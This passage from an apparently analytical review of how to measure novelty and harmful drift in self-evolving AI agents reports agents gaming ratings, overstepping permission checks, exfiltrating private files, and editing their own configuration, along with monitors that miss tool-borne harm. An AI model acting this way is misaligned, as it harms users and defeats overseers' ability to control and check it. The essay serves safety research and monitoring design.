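| 4 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 | arithmetic, summarizing |

By MODES's definitions, summarizing is a novelty at checkpoint 3, while the return of arithmetic at checkpoint 4 is only a change. Anyone could read the same information from the three accuracy curves. The record would become more useful with thousands of features, when nobody could inspect every curve. If relearning tests were added, it could also show which extinct abilities had left traces, which accuracy curves can't.

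None of the experiments described here computed evolutionary activity or the MODES measures for abilities or features, so this use of them is still a proposal. It would need a baseline for changes that occur by chance. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if a measure of distance between their answers was below 0.03, but models with the same learning history and different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart. Training several networks on the same data with different seeds could provide a similar baseline for a persistence record by showing how many appearances and extinctions vary from run to run.

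Researchers who keep feature records would also need to test how reliably they match features between checkpoints, because small errors add up over a long run. If each comparison between neighboring checkpoints fails to match 2% of the features that persist, only about 36% would still have an unbroken record after 50 comparisons. The other 64% would look extinct even if the network had kept every one.

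## When the measures miss or misreport meaningful change

A measure of change can give a false alarm by rising when nothing important has happened, or miss an important change by staying level. The table lists common errors of both kinds, with an observation that would reveal each one.

| Error | What moves | What stays level | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm: harmless variants pile up | diversity, novelty, total activity | performance and safety tests | switching the variants off |
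| False alarm: the system earns rewards for the measure | the rewarded measure | measures that earn no reward | a second measure kept out of the reward |
| Miss: one rare but important change | results of a relevant safety test | the count of new components, within its usual noise | repeating the same safety test at every checkpoint |
| Miss: a new lineage that has not yet passed the filter | the unfiltered count | filtered novelty | testing new components as soon as they appear |
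| Miss: an ability that appears only in untested conditions | perhaps the component count | scores on the existing tests | tests in unfamiliar conditions |
| Miss: the same components in a changed environment | age and use | change and novelty | retesting components when their setting changes |
| Miss: a change outside the log | nothing in the log | every logged statistic | comparing everything the agent can write to |

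### False alarms

Suppose an agent adds ten dated notes to its memory every day, never deletes any, and solves its tasks just as well without them. After 100 days it has 1,000 notes, with an average age of 50.5 days and a total activity of 50,500. Novelty stays at ten per day, and every note eventually passes the persistence filter. Subtracting a neutral shadow would cancel the activity, because the shadow's notes would never disappear either. It would not correct the growing diversity.

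Some measures of complexity have a similar weakness. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) points out that endless growth is trivial to achieve under any measure that has no upper limit on any infinite set of numbers. For example, if complexity means the number of binary digits, a program that counts upward achieves endless growth.

The most direct way to check whether new components produced a gain is to switch them off. Lin, Liu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) with agents that trade in simulated markets and store what they learn as memories or skills. On new episodes similar to those it had learned from, an agent using the SkillOpt method scored 0.763 higher than an agent that never updated itself. But across the test episodes, it did slightly better (by 0.032) with its skills switched off, so the skills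 may not have produced the gain. Switching off the skills of an agent using another method, SkillBoost, lowered its score by 1.238.

In older systems, people sometimes did this filtering themselves. EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to prune unproductive rules, as Ren and colleagues note. Even useful components may not build on one another. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) observes that activity statistics do not distinguish cumulative change from non-cumulative change or from recombination of existing traits. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to trace what each new component was built from.

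A false alarm is more likely when a system is rewarded for something close to what is being measured. In a model that Arend Hintze published in 2019, each agent's genome is a list of moves (left, right or forward) that traces a path across a grid. Agents are rewarded more for crossing squares that few others cross, so selection favors unusual paths. The complexity of the genomes, measured by their compressed size, rose exponentially, and so did the diversity between runs. But the agents still only followed paths, and Hintze found their behavior underwhelming.

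Hintze concluded that researchers need better definitions of complexity and diversity. Taylor, in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, instead blamed the model's design, because each symbol has a fixed meaning and the agents can never discover a new kind of action. These explanations are compatible, because the design prevented new kinds of behavior and the measures failed to show that none had appeared.

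Hintze did not reward the complexity or diversity scores directly. An agent rewarded for its number of new tools could raise that number just by renaming a variable in each one.

Language-model agents exploit scores when their records show which actions earned high ratings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave seven language models invented memories of past actions and their ratings. In one test, a medical agent responded to a user who had been shot by reassuring them and suggesting deep breathing, because similar answers had earned high ratings. On average, the models chose actions that harmed the user or another affected party in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memories. Telling them to treat the memories only as references reduced this to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, so the figures do not measure how often such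 records arise naturally.

### Missed changes

Suppose an agent produces an average of 12 new components per interval, with a standard deviation of 4. One more component, such as a rule that lets the agent act without asking permission, raises the count by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaging over more intervals makes a single addition even harder to detect. Over 64 intervals, it raises the average by 1/64, about 3% of the standard error. Measuring activity by population, as *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* does, gives a rare component even less weight.

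A single event can have a large effect that a count of new memories would miss. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated requests and tested its safety every ten rounds. Its safety remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. If the agent stored one memory per round, the count would have risen by ten over those rounds, as it did over any other ten. The repeated safety test revealed the change, though each test had only ten queries. Deleting the memory of the refund and testing again would show whether that memory caused the collapse.

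Averages across many runs can also hide rare losses. Lin and colleagues let agents learn about one type of market and then three others, and tested whether they still performed well in the first. With SkillOpt, the average loss was 0.528 greater than for the agent that never updated itself. The worst tenth of outcomes, where the average loss was 5.204 greater, accounted for about 99% of that difference.

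Persistence filters detect changes late. If a system produces one generation an hour and a lineage must survive 1,000 generations to be counted, a new lineage is counted about 42 days after it appears. A harmful lineage that dies out after 900 generations is active for more than five weeks and is never counted. A filter of 50 generations would reduce the delay to about two days but let through more variants that survived by luck. It therefore makes sense to test new components for harm as soon as they appear, and to use the filter only for measuring lasting novelty.

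Some changes have no visible effect until certain conditions arise. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as its standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again. The saved procedure raises a count of the agent's skills by one, just as a harmless skill would, and a test that doesn't call for the procedure won't detect the problem.

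A system may also look better or worse depending on how closely the test resembles its past experience. SkillOpt led by 0.763 in familiar conditions but trailed by 0.273 when Lin and colleagues changed how the agents observed the market or which traders they faced.

A component can become harmful without changing. In another case from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details, such as names and telephone numbers, from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Measured change and novelty would be zero when the agent reused the tool, while the tool's age and use would rise as they would for a successful tool. Testing the tool on medical records first would have revealed the problem.

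The log may cover too little of the system. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that the contents of an agent's memory can become a constraint on a plan, an input to a tool or a rule in a workflow. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that turns a workaround for a permission check into a general repair skill. Later tasks use the skill without retrieving the original observation, so a log of memory retrievals would not show where the behavior came from.

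*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in behavior only two weeks later. A log limited to tools and memories would have missed the edits, but a nightly comparison of all the agent's files would have found the first edit.

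Comparing files doesn't reveal every change. In another incident that Sheth and colleagues cite, an OpenClaw agent shortened its working context and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting its user's email. Detecting the lost instruction would require a record of the context the model received at each step.

Mao and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by controlling what could persist. Each task started in a new container with a new conversation, and they discarded everything except the skill library when the task ended. Experience could therefore affect later tasks only through the library. This is a good design for an experiment, but a deployed agent usually has to keep its files and accounts.

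### Harmful drift in self-evolving agents

Shao and colleagues call it misevolution when an agent's self-evolution leads to unintended and harmful results. They found it in agents that evolved their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Two later studies examined how these changes arise during ordinary work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories came only from harmless tasks. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving personal assistants with copies that could not change.

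| Study | What evolved | Harm measured | Without evolution | After evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | a coding agent's memory | harmful coding requests carried out | 1% | 21% |
| Shao and colleagues | a coding workflow | harmful coding requests carried out | 54% | 83% |
| Zhao and colleagues | memory, average of seven models | harmful web requests carried out (BrowserART) | 47% | 59% |
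| Zhao and colleagues | memory, average of seven models | harmful household requests carried out | 22% | 30% |
| Das and colleagues | instructions, memory or tools | unsafe behavior in all candidate tests | 24% | 32% |

The coding agent with an evolving memory also went from refusing 99.4% of harmful requests to refusing 54.4%. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested after self-training had become less safe. Over 200 steps of one such training method, safety declined gradually instead of collapsing after a single event.

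For tools, Shao and colleagues measured how often agents behaved unsafely but not how much this had increased. Agents based on eight language models created a tool for one task and then could reuse it in a riskier one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because the tool was vulnerable or the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience made all seven models less safe on all three benchmarks. They attribute this mainly to memories that show how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before evolving and 51% afterward, but only 38% when they replaced the memories with an equal amount of extra instructions, so longer prompts don't explain the effect. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse some harmless requests.

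Das and colleagues report a larger contrast in their final tests, where the evolved agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases and the unchanged agents in none. But their search procedure looked for tests that the unchanged agents would pass and the evolved agents would fail, so the zero is partly a result of selection. Across all candidate tests, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts and the unchanged agents failed 833 of 3,435. This comparison is fairer, though the same search generated many of the candidates. In the final tests, agents that evolved their tools failed 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those that evolved their instructions and 37.1% for those that evolved their memory.

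Performance scores would have hidden much of this harm. Das and colleagues' evolved agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. Mao and colleagues mixed malicious tasks with ordinary ones and tested 21 combinations of agents and evolution methods. Evolution improved results on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into a new session of ordinary tasks.

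None of these studies compares its harm figures with a novelty count, so whether a count would have revealed the harm appears to be untested. There are reasons to doubt that it would have. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, harm rose sharply at first and then stayed high. If the agents added memories at a steady rate, the number of new memories per interval would have been the same during the rise and the plateau. The workflow in the table ended up making three separate attempts and combining them. It became less safe because the combining step could favor a more detailed and more harmful answer, and a list of the workflow's components would not show that.

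Another result from Zhao and colleagues comes closest to linking a count to harm. GPT-4o behaved unsafely more often when it retrieved more memories for each task, even though each memory was harmless. But the experimenters set the number of memories retrieved, so that number did not measure how many new memories the agent had formed.

Mao and colleagues saved the skill library at every step, along with the skills that each update added or edited. Someone could calculate novelty from these records and test directly whether it predicts harm across the 21 combinations.

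### Testing for unanticipated change

We can call a change unanticipated only if someone made a forecast before it happened. For example, before each interval an observer might predict the agent's main change, giving a 60% chance to editing a tool, 30% to adding one, 8% to rewriting its instructions, and 2% to anything else. Rewriting the agent's instructions would then have a surprise of 3.6 bits, and a change in the last category would have 5.6 bits.

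A poor average score may reflect a poor forecaster, so the investigator should also score a simple rule that predicts each kind of event at its past frequency. Forecasting the next safety result separately from the next change would also help, because an observer may predict one well and the other badly. The studies of self-evolving agents above do not report such forecasts, so this part of the method remains a proposal for those agents.

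The "anything else" category matters because a fixed list of labels can hide new kinds of events. *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) argues, as skeptics do, that open-ended systems outgrow their measures, and it recommends studying mechanisms instead of only trying to quantify open-endedness. Events in the "anything else" category can show that the list no longer fits, although the category can't describe the new behavior. In the example, the observer expects about four such events in 200 intervals, so fifteen would be strong evidence that the list needs revising.

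Zhao and colleagues sorted the causes of newly unsafe responses into three categories, whose shares add up to 100% for every model. Any fourth kind of cause could therefore only have been counted under one of those three. An "other" category would have avoided this if several people had assigned the labels independently and agreed on when to use it.

Researchers have planted known changes, though not to test novelty counts on self-evolving agents. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects to create 371 samples, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of them. When instructed to check for safety, that model refused 69.0%. To interpret this detection rate, we would also need to know how often the model refuses clean projects, since an agent that refused everything would score 100%.

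Lin and colleagues reversed a market relation in the environment after three learning episodes. They then tested each agent on the new relation after zero, one and two examples. After two examples, a method that stored single pieces of evidence had improved by 0.716 more than the agent that never updated itself, while a method based on reflection had improved by 0.331 less. No method adapted reliably. Because the experimenters knew when the relation changed, they could measure how quickly each agent responded.

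Das and colleagues report both misses and false alarms for a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. They tested it on failures found by their search instead of planted ones. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). It caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs from agents that evolved their tools, because the danger may lie in a tool's code without appearing in the reasoning.

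These rates would be less reassuring if harm were rare. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 96 harmless ones.

To test a novelty count in the same way, an investigator could plant a harmful rule in some copies of an agent and a harmless one in others. Suppose the count, with its mean of 12 and standard deviation of 4, is roughly normally distributed and triggers an alarm above 20. The alarm would go off in about 2.3% of ordinary intervals and about 4.0% of intervals with one additional change, so it would miss about 96% of the planted rules.

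Planted changes show only how well a method detects similar changes, so someone other than the measure's designer should choose and hide them. The number of tests also limits what a good result can show. A method that finds all 20 planted changes could still have a true miss rate as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### From unpredictable artifacts to unpredictable harm

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI is unpredictable by definition, which makes it difficult to judge in advance whether a system's future output will remain safe. They use the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer who stops learning will always encounter later artifacts that are harder to predict. They give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, some of which may be harmless while others could make dangerous biological agents possible.

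A higher average surprise does not always mean a lower average probability, so the step from loss to probability has a small gap. Suppose an observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, for a surprise of 1 bit. For a later artifact, the observer gives what actually appears a probability of 0.95 half the time and 0.10 the other half. The average surprise rises to about 1.7 bits, but the average probability also rises, to 0.525. Stating the conclusion in terms of surprise would close this gap.

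Inferring harm from unpredictable artifacts is a more serious problem. If a system produces ever less predictable chess puzzles and can do nothing else, an observer can be confident that the next puzzle will be harmless without being able to predict what it will be.

Artifacts can become harder to predict without making harm harder to predict. Suppose a system picks one of 1,000 equally likely designs, 1% of which are harmful. If the number of designs grows to 1,000,000 and the harmful share stays at 1%, the surprise of each design doubles from about 10 bits to about 20, but the chance of picking a harmful one is still 1%.

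Being able to predict an artifact doesn't guarantee that an observer can predict the harm it causes, either. An observer could have known every line of code in the tool for removing personal details and still not have expected the agent to use it on medical records. Predicting the artifact is enough to predict the harm only if the harm depends on the artifact alone and the observer knows how it depends on it.

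Sheth and colleagues treat harm separately from novelty in their formulas. They define risk as the harm that an observer at time t expects from a future artifact. By their definition, safety certification fails if this expected harm is acceptable for one artifact but too high for a later one. The novelty condition does not imply that this will happen. They similarly acknowledge that alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

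Both risk estimates also come from the observer's knowledge at time t, so the formula describes danger the observer already expects. Detecting unanticipated harm would require comparing the estimate with the harm that occurred, which recorded forecasts would allow.

The definition also requires that artifacts become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the system's history. The unpredictability that Sheth and colleagues derive applies to an observer who stops learning. Their result is a good argument against relying on a single safety assessment before deployment, but it doesn't show that continued monitoring must get worse.

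A weaker version of their argument still seems right. If people can't predict what a system will produce, they can't approve each artifact in advance. They have to limit what any artifact can do, for example by keeping the system away from real accounts and equipment, or rely on patterns in the harm itself. Sheth and colleagues recommend limits of this kind. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such patterns exist. The contents of each memory were hard to predict, but harm increased in all 21 model-benchmark pairings, so a forecaster who had seen the first few results could probably have predicted the direction of the rest.
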